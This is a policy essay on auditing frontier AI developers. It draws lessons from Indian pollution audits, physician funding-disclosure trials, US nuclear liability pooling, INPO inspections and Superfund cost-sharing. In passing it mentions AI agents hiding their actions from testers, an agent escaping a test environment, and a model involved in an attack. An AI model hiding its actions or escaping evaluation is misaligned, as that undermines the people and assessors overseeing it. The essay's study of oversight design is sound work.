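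Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. If a company replaced the monitor a week after the audit, it could no longer cite the report as evidence that its agents were under control. Periodic reviews could cover things that change slowly, such as how managers make decisions about safety, while software could track daily changes.

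To protect independence, the same proposal would require auditors and companies to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor. People would have to wait before moving between an audit firm and a developer, because an auditor who hopes to join the company soon may not want to upset it. The auditor would choose its own measures, and the company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay for the audit. Where no single organisation has enough expertise, several could work together.

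SAFA could write the standard contract and enforce the waiting periods. Certifying auditors is more delicate, because an assessor that angers one developer today may lose that developer's work, but one that lost SAFA's certificate might lose every client. If the developers controlled SAFA, they would together have more power over assessors than any of them has alone. Even if they rarely used that power, assessors would become careful not to anger them.

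Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to supervise the firms that audit public companies. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, as SAFA presumably could, but the government would have final approval of its standards. If SAFA began without government approval of its standards, it could at least give an assessor written reasons for withdrawing accreditation and let someone outside the industry hear an appeal.

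### Outside assessors in law

A law could address the problem of companies leaving, though existing rules mostly let the developer choose its assessor. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it promise to have qualified, independent external evaluators assess their riskiest models. They are excused if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and find none. The developer appoints the evaluator and presumably pays for the evaluation.

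California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, is less demanding. It requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any. A company can therefore comply by disclosing that outsiders played little part. That disclosure is still useful to customers who want to know whether anyone else has checked the developer's claims.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill. Under it, a developer could no longer avoid scrutiny by letting an evaluator's contract lapse. But if the law let developers choose their evaluators, it would also create steady demand for lenient ones, so it would need rules on who could serve as an evaluator.

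A developer required to admit an assessor could still ignore its findings unless it were also required to act on them. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants common measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and an obligation to correct the faults.

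The Cato Institute is more comfortable with the Accord letting developers pick an auditor without a government licence, because licensing can be slow and rigid. That is a fair point in such a young field, where badly written licensing rules might exclude the best researchers. The worry that auditors will be lenient remains, though private certification could reduce it if the certifying body were independent.

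### The competition-law problem

American competition law makes the mutual auditor risky even if everyone involved is sincere. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification. An agreement to limit output is a classic example, and a coordinated pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

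Felstead thinks the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each decides independently whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. A formal agreement to pause together carries the highest risk. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products, so a court might treat the contracts as a disguised agreement among the companies. The features that make a pause work, such as notification, verification and penalties for leaving, are also good evidence that an agreement exists.

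Safety may not be an adequate defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Frontier AI may be a different case, because the possible harms are catastrophic and most of the people exposed to them have not bought anything from the companies, so they cannot protect themselves by choosing another supplier. Felstead concedes that a court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause that followed a failed test. A company's lawyers might still advise against being the first to find out whether a court would be. A successful private plaintiff can recover three times its losses, so $200 million of harm could cost the defendants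 $600 million. State attorneys general could also sue, even if the federal authorities decided not to.

The Justice Department and the FTC have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and have received several requests to protect work on AI safety. Felstead wants new guidance on when courts should weigh a pausing agreement on its merits. He thinks a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would be simpler, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he does not expect Congress to pass one soon. He also opposes a general exemption for AI companies, because they could use it to cover ordinary collusion.

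SAFA would face less legal risk if it only set testing methods and left each company to decide what to release. The risk would grow if the founders agreed to release nothing without SAFA's approval. The companies' lawyers may therefore be most willing to support the weakest version of the plan.

### The fear of rules written against smaller rivals

The other competition worry is that the three founders would write rules that suited themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needed guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Gomez competes with these companies, so he has his own interest in who writes the rules, but he is right that the founders have one too.

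Even an identical rule can burden a small company much more than a large one. A $1 million audit would be a trivial expense for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but it would take 5 percent of revenue from a company with $20 million. Developers of open models might also be unable to comply with some rules. If SAFA required every developer to be able to tighten a model's safeguards after release, a company that runs its model on its own computers could do this in a day. A developer whose model anyone can download could not, because users would already have their own copies.

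Such a rule might still be justified. Nobody can recall a downloadable model if it turns out to give serious help with biological weapons, which is a good reason to test it more carefully before release. The rule could both make the public safer and earn the founders a great deal of money, so their motives are hard to judge from the rule alone.

Supporters of SAFA can reply that its standards would apply only to models above a capability threshold, so a small developer with a less capable model would have no standards to meet. Leaving Meta and many open-model developers out of the first round also makes it harder to claim that the plan is mainly an attack on them. But a developer that is exempt at first may have no say while the founders write the rules, and could be bound by them two years later when its models improve. SAFA could meet much of this objection by giving open-model developers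 seats before their models reach the threshold.

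## Two experiments on who pays: pollution audits and drug trials

If SAFA starts as planned, the developers whose models it covers will probably pay for most of it. Critics of such arrangements usually have two worries, which they often treat as one. An assessor who depends on a company for money may report what the company wants, and outsiders may refuse to believe the assessor even when the report is accurate. Changing who pays could solve either problem without solving the other. For example, people may trust a charity with a good reputation even when its report is poor.

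These effects are hard to separate in AI because nobody has a true measurement of the risk to compare with the assessor's report. Researchers in other fields have separated them. In India, economists changed how pollution auditors were selected and paid, then compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements. In the United States, researchers gave doctors the same descriptions of drug trials with different funders named, and asked how much the doctors believed the results.

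### Factories that hired their own auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside pollution audits at many industrial plants since 1996, when its High Court decided that government inspections were not working. Each plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollution in its wastewater and smoke, and report to both the plant and the state regulator. A plant that filed no audit risked closure.

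The system had many formal safeguards. Auditors needed particular degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could remove an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. A certifying body for AI assessors might well adopt similar rules, but in Gujarat they achieved little. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

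Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

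- **Random assignment:** the researchers assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to use.
- **Central payment:** a common pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- **Repeat checks:** staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places.
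- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks received 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

#### What the auditors reported

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also ordered surprise repeat checks at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors' readings were especially inaccurate for particles in boiler smoke. Auditors placed 73 percent of these plants in a narrow band just below the legal limit, but the checks placed only 19 percent there. Auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, while the checks found 59 percent. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to put it just below the limit, so that the plant passes without looking suspiciously clean.

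Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, leaving roughly one false report in 20 readings. Some cheating continued under the new system, where auditors placed 39 percent of smoke readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the checks.

Some firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new system. Because this compares the same firms under each system, the difference can't be explained by the new system attracting more honest firms. The change in their circumstances must have affected what they reported.

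#### What the plants did

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower under the new system, and most of the improvement was in water pollution. Part of the estimated difference comes from extremely high readings at a few plants under the old system. Capping those readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

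The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters, probably because of how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but rarely did so when a plant was slightly over, so those plants had little to fear from an honest audit.

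Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and helped pay for this one, the regulator's leaders in 2012 approved random assignment, a fixed fee and repeat checks by academics, and put these changes into force in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the experiment with the change.

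### What central payment did on its own

The Gujarat experiment combined payment from a common fund with random assignment and repeat checks, so its results do not show that central payment alone makes assessors honest. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately. Testing every combination of the four parts would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30.

There are also good reasons to think central payment would do little by itself. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would want a reputation for leniency, since that would bring in more work no matter who paid. If the researchers had assigned the auditors but nobody had checked their readings, an auditor could have collected the fee without visiting the plant, or collected it and taken a bribe from the plant too.

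The data contain some hints about the other parts of the reform. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when auditors began to receive a bonus for accuracy. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, though the researchers did not randomise its timing and something else may have changed. There is also tentative evidence that audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the old system after a surprise check showed them that those plants could be checked too. Both findings concern checking the auditor's work. No comparable evidence isolates the effect of central payment, the part of the reform that proposals for a pooled AI fund most resemble.

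The Gujarat pool also differed from the proposed AI funds in that the researchers had raised its money for the study. The experiment therefore did not test whether companies would keep contributing to a fund that paid for unwelcome reports about them.

### Doctors who saw the funder's name

The evidence on belief comes from Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*. They approached 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 took part. Each read three abstracts (short summaries of scientific papers) describing invented trials of three invented drugs, one each for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina (chest pain caused by heart disease).

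Each abstract had nine versions, combining three levels of rigour with three funding statements. In the most rigorous version of the cholesterol trial, patients took either the new drug or an established one for 36 months, without knowing which, and the researchers counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. In the least rigorous version, the trial lasted four months, everyone knew who was taking the drug, and the researchers measured only cholesterol. Each version named either the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, or a large drug company as the funder, or did not mention funding. Each doctor read a randomly chosen version.

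The doctors rated the trials on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the approximate effects reported in *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?*, a Scientific American article by the physician Jalees Rehman. Each figure is an odds ratio, the number by which the odds of a higher rating are multiplied.

| Doctors' rating | High rigour compared with low | NIH funding compared with company funding |
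|---|---|---|
| Rigour of the methods | Nearly 8 | About 2 |
| Confidence in the conclusion | 5 to 6 | About 2 |
| Willingness to prescribe | Nearly 5 | About 2 |

If a third of doctors would give a company-funded trial at least 5 out of 7 for confidence, doubling the odds means that about half, rather than two thirds, would give the same trial that score with NIH funding.

The doctors were good at recognising strong methods, and the methods affected their ratings much more than funding did. But they rated identically described methods as less rigorous when a company had paid for the trial. They marked down even large, well-designed trials, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012). Since the work was the same, the experiment isolates the effect of the funding statement on what readers believe.

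#### How far to trust the estimate

When a company had paid for the trial, the abstract named the company and listed the lead author as a consultant to it, so some of the doctors' distrust may have been of the author. Rehman also suggests that NIH funding works as a mark of quality, because many of its review panels fund only about the top 10 percent of proposals. That cannot be the whole explanation, because, as The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out, company-funded trials also did worse than those with no funding statement.

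The setting was also artificial. The doctors knew that the drugs were imaginary. They also knew that the experiment was about funding disclosures, according to *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a blog post from NEJM, the medical journal that published the experiment. This may have made them pay more attention to the funder than they would at work. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a separate randomised trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence. Kesselheim's experiment is good evidence that a funder's name can reduce trust, but the usual effect may be smaller than the one it measured.

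#### Why a reader might reasonably doubt a sound trial

Kesselheim and colleagues worried about their result, because doctors who distrust a good trial may not give patients a useful drug. Jeffrey Drazen, the journal's editor, argued in an editorial that readers should judge a trial by its design, data and fairness of reporting, not by its funder. He added that government-funded researchers also have careers to advance.

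Rehman replied that the distrust has some basis. He cites a review of heart-disease trials published between 2000 and 2005, in which 67 percent of those funded only by for-profit organisations favoured the newer treatment, compared with 49 percent of those with non-profit or government funding. Companies may just choose more promising treatments to test, but an abstract cannot show whether the sponsor withheld data, left other trials unpublished or had a ghostwriter draft the paper. The Incidental Economist argues that if these practices are more common in company-funded work, it is rational to trust that work less, though nobody knows exactly how much less.

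Suppose 100 company-funded trials and 100 government-funded trials have equally good abstracts, but 20 of the company trials and five of the government trials have a serious hidden flaw. A sensible reader would give any one company trial an 80 percent chance of being sound, and any one government trial a 95 percent chance. The 80 sound company trials lose credibility because of the 20 flawed ones. Their sponsors can recover it only by letting readers see more of the work, so Kesselheim and colleagues recommended publishing trial plans and data, and having independent reviewers check the outcomes.

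Doctors rated trials with no funding statement above those with disclosed company funding, so an honest sponsor does worse than one that says nothing, unless everyone has to disclose. Robertson, who co-authored the experiment, had already argued in *The Money Blind* (2011) that disclosure rules were ineffective and that an intermediary should stand between the companies' money and the researchers.

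### What carries over to frontier AI

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. Frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen leading developers in the United States, and some subjects may have only one or two qualified assessors. Drawing an assessor at random from a list of two would achieve little, and each developer would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with both. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding every expert with a conflict of interest could leave too few auditors. They suggest that the field may need different safeguards, and that any departure from the usual rules should be justified in public.

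The randomness of the assignment may have been less useful than the rule that a plant could not dismiss an auditor whose findings it disliked. An outside body could apply the same rule to AI developers by appointing an assessor for two or three years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an assessor of training records surely does. They also note that reputation may matter more in a market with few auditors, but recent American experience suggests to them that this is not enough to keep reports reliable.

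A developer can also influence an assessment without choosing or paying the assessor. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a proposal for auditing AI, warns that an outside audit may differ little from an internal one if the audited company selects and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor can examine and faces few consequences. Assigning and paying assessors centrally would fix only the first of these problems. The developer could still decide which checkpoints or which month's records the assessor sees, whereas the auditors in Gujarat had a fixed list of pollutants to measure.

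#### Repeat checks by a second assessor

Repeat checks are the most promising part of the reform for AI, but they need a measurement on which two honest testers would roughly agree. Pollution audits had legal limits and standard instruments. In AI, the institutes of Singapore and South Korea got very different results for one of the agents they both tested, though there was no reason to suspect either of dishonesty.

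Paying assessors for accuracy would be risky for the same reason. Suppose one assessor spends a month finding an unusual way to make a model hide its actions, and a second assessor looks for a week and finds nothing. A formula that rewarded agreement would pay the first assessor less for better work. Assessors would learn to report what they expected others to find, even though the most important discoveries in a new field are likely to be ones that others have missed.

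A second assessor could still check the more routine parts of the work by rerunning the same tests on the same checkpoint with the same software, or by scoring transcripts again without seeing the original scores. Suppose the first assessor wrongly cleared 25 of the 500 transcripts it scored. If a competent second assessor scores a random 100 again, the chance that they include at least one of the 25 is more than 99 percent. If the first assessor wrongly cleared only one transcript, the chance of including it is 20 percent. Random checks are therefore good at catching an assessor who is habitually lenient, which was the problem in Gujarat, but much less reliable for catching one serious incident that somebody has left out.

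These checks would be possible only if developers kept the evidence. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. A contract could require the developer to preserve the tested checkpoint, the transcripts and the test software for a year. The second assessor could work on the developer's secure computers, so that no further copies of confidential material left the company.

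#### Fees and consequences

The fixed fee would also be easy to copy. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should not depend on an audit's results, but the Gujarat experiment shows that the amount matters too. The low price there suggested that auditors might not be doing the work. If AI assessors published their fees and the number of days they had spent, readers could notice when a fee seemed too low for the work. Assessors who take no fee could instead publish what the work cost and who funded it.

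The law in Gujarat required the audits and the regulator could close a plant, yet about three in ten plants in the sample filed no report in a given year. There are signs that the dirtiest plants under the old system were more likely not to file. A voluntary AI scheme could easily lose more of the companies it most needs to examine. More accurate reports might also change little if no one acts on them, as happened with plants slightly over the pollution limit.

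#### Whether anyone would believe the reports

Doctors could read how a trial was done, and its methods mattered more to them than its funder. Readers of an AI assessment often cannot see how it was done, because the developer has redacted much of the evidence. They will probably rely more on who paid and on the assessor's reputation, though neither experiment tested that. As a result, they may trust an assessor who takes no money from developers more than the evidence justifies, and trust a sound report too little because a developer paid for it.

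A second assessor could also help here, if it saw the unredacted evidence and could say publicly whether it agreed with the first. Researchers could measure how much this helps by repeating Kesselheim's experiment with AI reports. They could give officials and business customers the same assessment, vary the named funder and whether a second opinion is included, and ask whether they would approve the model for use.

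## When findings set the bill: nuclear power and hazardous-waste sites

Changing who pays the assessor affects only the cost of the assessment. If the findings also determine how developers split the much larger costs of safeguards and any damage, a developer may accept a neutral, centrally paid assessor and still fight hard over the findings.

The parties can keep the assessor out of the division of costs by agreeing on a formula before the work begins, or by leaving the division to an insurer, a court or later negotiation. But the findings still affect the total cost. The American nuclear industry and the companies that clean up hazardous waste have dealt with this problem for decades.

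### No known rule in frontier AI

No known agreement between frontier developers says how to share the costs of mitigation or harm, though a confidential contract could. After the 2025 exercise, Anthropic and OpenAI each remained responsible for fixing their own models. METR's four participants had no shared costs to divide. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share the cost of research, but a member that finds a flaw in its own model pays for the repair itself.

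The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) may not change this. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists SAFA's expected jobs, and dividing the cost of safeguards or of an accident is not among them, though the founders could still add it.

Developers have not needed such a rule so far, because each builds its own safeguards and bears its own delays. They would need one if they ran a safeguard together, created a shared compensation fund, or accepted a mutual auditor whose finding about one company could stop the others.

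### A $300 million example

In this example, which uses invented figures, three developers agree to run a $300 million programme of shared safeguards, such as a system for spotting a customer who splits a dangerous project between several companies' models. An assessor gives them risk scores of 50, 30 and 20. They could pay in proportion to their scores, or according to a fixed key, a set of percentages agreed before the assessment. The key here is 40, 35 and 25 percent, based on their revenue.

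| Developer | Shares follow the scores | First developer's score cut to 40 | Fixed key |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $150 million | $133 million | $120 million |
| Second | $90 million | $100 million | $105 million |
| Third | $60 million | $67 million | $75 million |

If the first developer's score is cut from 50 to 40, the total falls to 90 and the developer pays 40/90 of the bill. It saves about $17 million, which the other two must cover even though their own models haven't changed. They therefore have a reason to oppose the cut even if the first developer deserves it, and this draws the assessor, whose job is to measure risk, into a dispute about money.

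The fixed key ends that argument because no developer can lower its share of the bill by getting a score changed. The developers may still disagree about the key, but they can do so before anyone knows the results and without involving the assessor.

Under the fixed key, all three developers would still gain if the assessor found the programme unnecessary, saving $120 million, $105 million and $75 million. The first developer's saving would be about seven times what it could save by having its score cut under the other rule. If the assessor found that a $200 million version would be enough, each developer would save a third of its payment.

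The fixed key also removes a useful conflict of interest between developers. When each developer's share depends on its score, the second developer pays less if the assessor finds more wrong with the first. Raising the first developer's score to 60 would cut the second's bill from $90 million to about $82 million. This gives the second developer a reason to point out faults that the first would prefer to hide, though also a reason to exaggerate them. With a fixed key, no developer saves money by exposing another's faults, while all three can save money by agreeing that the risk is small.

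The developers would have less of a common interest in a mild finding if the money were collected in advance and not returned. They could pay $300 million into a fund for safety work, and if the assessor found the shared safeguards unnecessary, the fund would spend the money on something else. The finding would then not change what they paid into the fund, but it could still affect them financially by delaying a product, worrying customers or helping someone sue.

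### Equal payments after a nuclear accident

The American nuclear power industry has long divided accident costs by a fixed formula. Under the Price-Anderson Act, passed in 1957 and amended several times since, reactor owners accept liability for harm to the public from an accident, up to a limit. In return for the limit, they must carry insurance and contribute to the cost of one another's accidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current figures.

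The money comes in two layers. Each plant site must have $500 million of ordinary liability insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all large reactors in the country split the excess equally per reactor. Each share is called a retrospective premium because owners pay it after the accident. The maximum is about $158 million per reactor, or about $166 million with a possible 5 percent surcharge. With 95 reactors taking part, the two layers can provide up to about $16.3 billion. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any one year.

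An accident that caused $5 billion of damage would use up the site's $500 million insurance policy and leave $4.5 billion uncovered. Owners would then owe about $47 million per reactor, which they could pay over two years. Nobody would need to assess each reactor's safety to send out the bills, because the owner of a reactor across the country with a perfect safety record would owe as much as the owner of one that had narrowly avoided the same accident.

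The rule sets each owner's share of the bill, but someone still has to decide the total, and owners still gain from a low estimate of the damage. If the courts put the damage at $3 billion, each reactor would owe about $26 million, so the owner of a reactor 2,000 miles away would save about $21 million. In severe cases, the owners must give up most of their legal defences, which makes it harder for them to delay compensation by arguing about fault.

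The formula has never been fully tested, because no accident has exceeded the first layer. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Private insurers had $140 million available at the time. It is therefore uncertain how reliably owners would pay retrospective premiums. A company whose only valuable asset is a reactor might have trouble finding the money. *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the rules for plants owned by limited liability companies.

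#### Disputes about what counts

A fixed cost-sharing key has to define the unit it charges, and a small change to that definition can greatly change what a participant owes. The Price-Anderson Act charges retrospective premiums per reactor, but Congress made an exception for plants that consist of several small reactors. Under the exception, a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would count as one reactor and owe at most about $166 million, instead of up to $996 million. Reactors below 100 megawatts owe no retrospective premium.

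There may be good reasons to treat small reactors this way, but the difference shows what companies will lobby over once they cannot argue about their own safety. If AI developers agreed to pay equal amounts per frontier model, they would argue about whether a cheaper version of a model counted separately. A company might also combine several products into one.

#### The liability limit

Critics regard the limit on liability as a subsidy, because it protects owners from the full cost of the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. For a similar accident at three American reactors, the limit would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether to provide more. Supporters reply that victims get a reliable source of compensation, possibly sooner than they would through ordinary lawsuits.

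Both sides have a point about the liability limit, which also affects evaluation. Once estimated damage clearly exceeds the limit, owners have no financial stake in how much higher the estimate goes, because someone else will bear the rest. That makes it easier for them to be honest about how bad a catastrophe could be, but gives them less reason to prevent one.

### Safety ratings and property insurance

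The same industry uses a different rule for damage to the plants themselves. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site, so that an owner can stabilise and decontaminate the plant after an accident. The only insurer that provides this cover is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company owned by the industry it insures. NEIL takes account of safety ratings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

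The nuclear industry founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. Every two years or so, INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each site. The team includes permanent staff and people on loan from other nuclear companies, but nobody from the company under inspection. They spend about two weeks at the site and several more preparing and reviewing their findings. They inspect the equipment and observe how people do their jobs, including how operators deal with emergencies in a simulator.

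INPO then gives the site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. In 2010, about 40 percent of sites had a 1 and between 10 and 15 percent had a 3 or 4. A 5 means the plant has problems serious enough for it to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) charged less to sites with the best grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). NEIL's representatives could read the grades at INPO's office but could not take copies. In August 2010, INPO's president, Jim Ellis, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that the rating was a factor in a reactor's insurance costs, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. NEIL may have changed the details since.

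These accounts do not include the size of the discount, and the rating is only one factor in what an owner pays. Aon's *U.S. Power Industry Update* (2018), an insurance broker's newsletter, describes how owners could reduce their premiums by accepting a larger deductible, the part of a loss they pay themselves. NEIL also distributed money to policyholders and gave credits to owners who renewed their policies. Two plants with the same INPO grade could therefore have quite different insurance costs.

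This arrangement separates the jobs fairly well. INPO judges the plant, NEIL sets the premium, and an inspector who finds a faulty procedure does not have to calculate what it will cost the owner. But the owner and INPO's staff both know that a bad grade can raise the premium, so the owner still has a financial reason to argue with the inspector.

A bad evaluation can also have far worse consequences for an owner than a higher premium. In the 1980s INPO repeatedly reported safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees had been sleeping on the job. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down, and a panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs. The company's management would have had plenty of reason to want a better report even if NEIL had ignored INPO's grades.

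#### Why owners stay in

INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but NEIL required owners to belong or to show that they had equally good oversight elsewhere. By the time of the oil-spill inquiry, no owner had ever tried to leave. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power on Substack, considers it almost impossible to insure a plant that is not a member. Since the regulator requires the insurance, an owner that left INPO might have trouble keeping its plant open.

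This is one of the nuclear system's strongest features, because it addresses the weakness SAFA would have, since SAFA's members could resign after an unwelcome report. But it depends on the government's insurance requirement. An AI insurer could also insist on regular assessments, but a developer that disliked them could go without insurance unless a law or a large customer required it.

### What confidentiality does for candour

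INPO keeps its evaluations private and sends the detailed results to the company's chief executive and the site's managers. At a private meeting once a year, INPO's president reads out every site's grade to the chief executives of all the nuclear companies, and an executive whose site has received a 4 has to explain why. INPO shares useful lessons with the rest of the industry without naming the site.

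A plant engineer might know that operators routinely skip a safety check because it takes too long. If the evaluation were public, admitting this could lead to bad press, a lawsuit and trouble with the company's managers. Under INPO's confidentiality rules, the engineer can tell a visitor who runs a similar plant and may have solved the same problem. The chief executive will hear about it and can pay for a solution. People plausibly say more under these conditions, though nobody has tested this by comparing INPO with and without confidentiality.

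The confidentiality is limited. Other chief executives learn the grade, the insurer can see it, and INPO tells the NRC if it finds serious problems at a plant. An owner that speaks frankly therefore still takes a financial risk. The confidentiality mainly protects it from exposure to the public and to people who might use an isolated admission against it.

The drawback is that outsiders cannot check whether INPO is too lenient with the companies that fund it and whose executives sit on its board. GAO found in 1991 that even the regulator, the NRC, did not routinely use INPO's evaluation reports. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the NRC has its own inspectors and can close a plant.

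AI developers could copy INPO's confidentiality much more easily than they could copy the NRC. If they copied only the confidentiality, the public would have to trust an industry body whose reports it could not read, with no regulator doing its own inspections. METR's combination of private and public reports gives outsiders more information.

Removing names also works better in a large industry. In 2010 there were 66 nuclear sites, so a lesson about a faulty valve at an unnamed plant was hard to trace. With five frontier developers, describing an agent that escaped from a particular kind of test environment might identify the company. An assessor could wait six months before sharing the lesson, or combine it with similar cases, but waiting would leave the other developers exposed to the same fault for longer.

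### One investigation before the final division

At a hazardous-waste site, companies often have to start paying before anyone knows which contamination each one caused. Under the Superfund law, the US government can make companies pay for cleaning up a site if they owned it, ran it, or sent or carried waste there. Most sites have several potentially liable parties, and the Environmental Protection Agency encourages them to do the work together (EPA, 2013).

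The work begins with an investigation of which chemicals are in the soil and water, how far they have spread and what could be done about them. The liable companies can carry it out under an agreement with EPA. Mackey (2022) issued a standard text for such agreements in *Issuance of 2022 Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act Model Remedial*. Parties can also share later stages. In EPA's *Administrative Settlement Agreement and Order on Consent* (2025), the Port of Seattle, the City of Seattle and King County agreed to jointly design part of a harbour clean-up.

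#### How provisional shares can work

Companies can hire one investigator before they agree on how to divide the final costs. Each can pay a provisional share and state in writing that paying it is not an admission of responsibility. Superfund gives this some legal support. *Making Sense of Superfund Allocation Decisions* (Dahlquist, 2001) explains that a company liable for a clean-up can seek contribution from the others, which means recovering money from those who should have paid more.

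In another invented example, three companies pay $1 million each for a $3 million investigation. It finds that the first company's solvent is responsible for most of the contamination, and the companies settle on final shares of 60, 25 and 15 percent. The first company's share of the investigation becomes $1.8 million, so it pays another $800,000. The second gets back $250,000 and the third $550,000. If the clean-up costs $50 million, they owe $30 million, $12.5 million and $7.5 million.

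The provisional shares let the investigation begin without a long argument, and the companies paid for one set of samples instead of three. But the first company had far more at stake in the samples than in its share of the fee. It would have had good reason to object to drilling where it had dumped its solvent, or to suggest more drilling where the others had left their waste.

The companies also need to state clearly which shares are provisional. The law firm Honigman describes a dispute in which one company, BFI, had told the rest of its group that it would insist on changing its share before any of them signed an amended agreement with the government. The court held that BFI's silence earlier in the negotiations did not oblige it to accept the group's later terms. In another case, a court allowed a group to enforce a written agreement in principle against one of its members. A sentence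 stating that the final division is still open would cost much less than litigation over which precedent applies.

#### How the facts affect the final shares

EPA can prepare a non-binding estimate of the percentage of the costs each company should pay. According to The Practical Real Estate Lawyer (2012), it usually does so during the investigation. The companies can reject the estimate, but they know that the evidence may be used to divide the costs while the investigator is still collecting it.

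If negotiations fail, a court divides the costs according to what it considers fair. Leaving the final division of costs until later can delay a dispute for a long time without preventing it. At the Boarhead Farms site in Pennsylvania, the parties were still fighting after nearly three decades of EPA involvement. Judge Jordan's opinion on appeal dealt with evidence of how much waste different companies had sent, whether some had failed to cooperate, and how much others had already paid in settlements.

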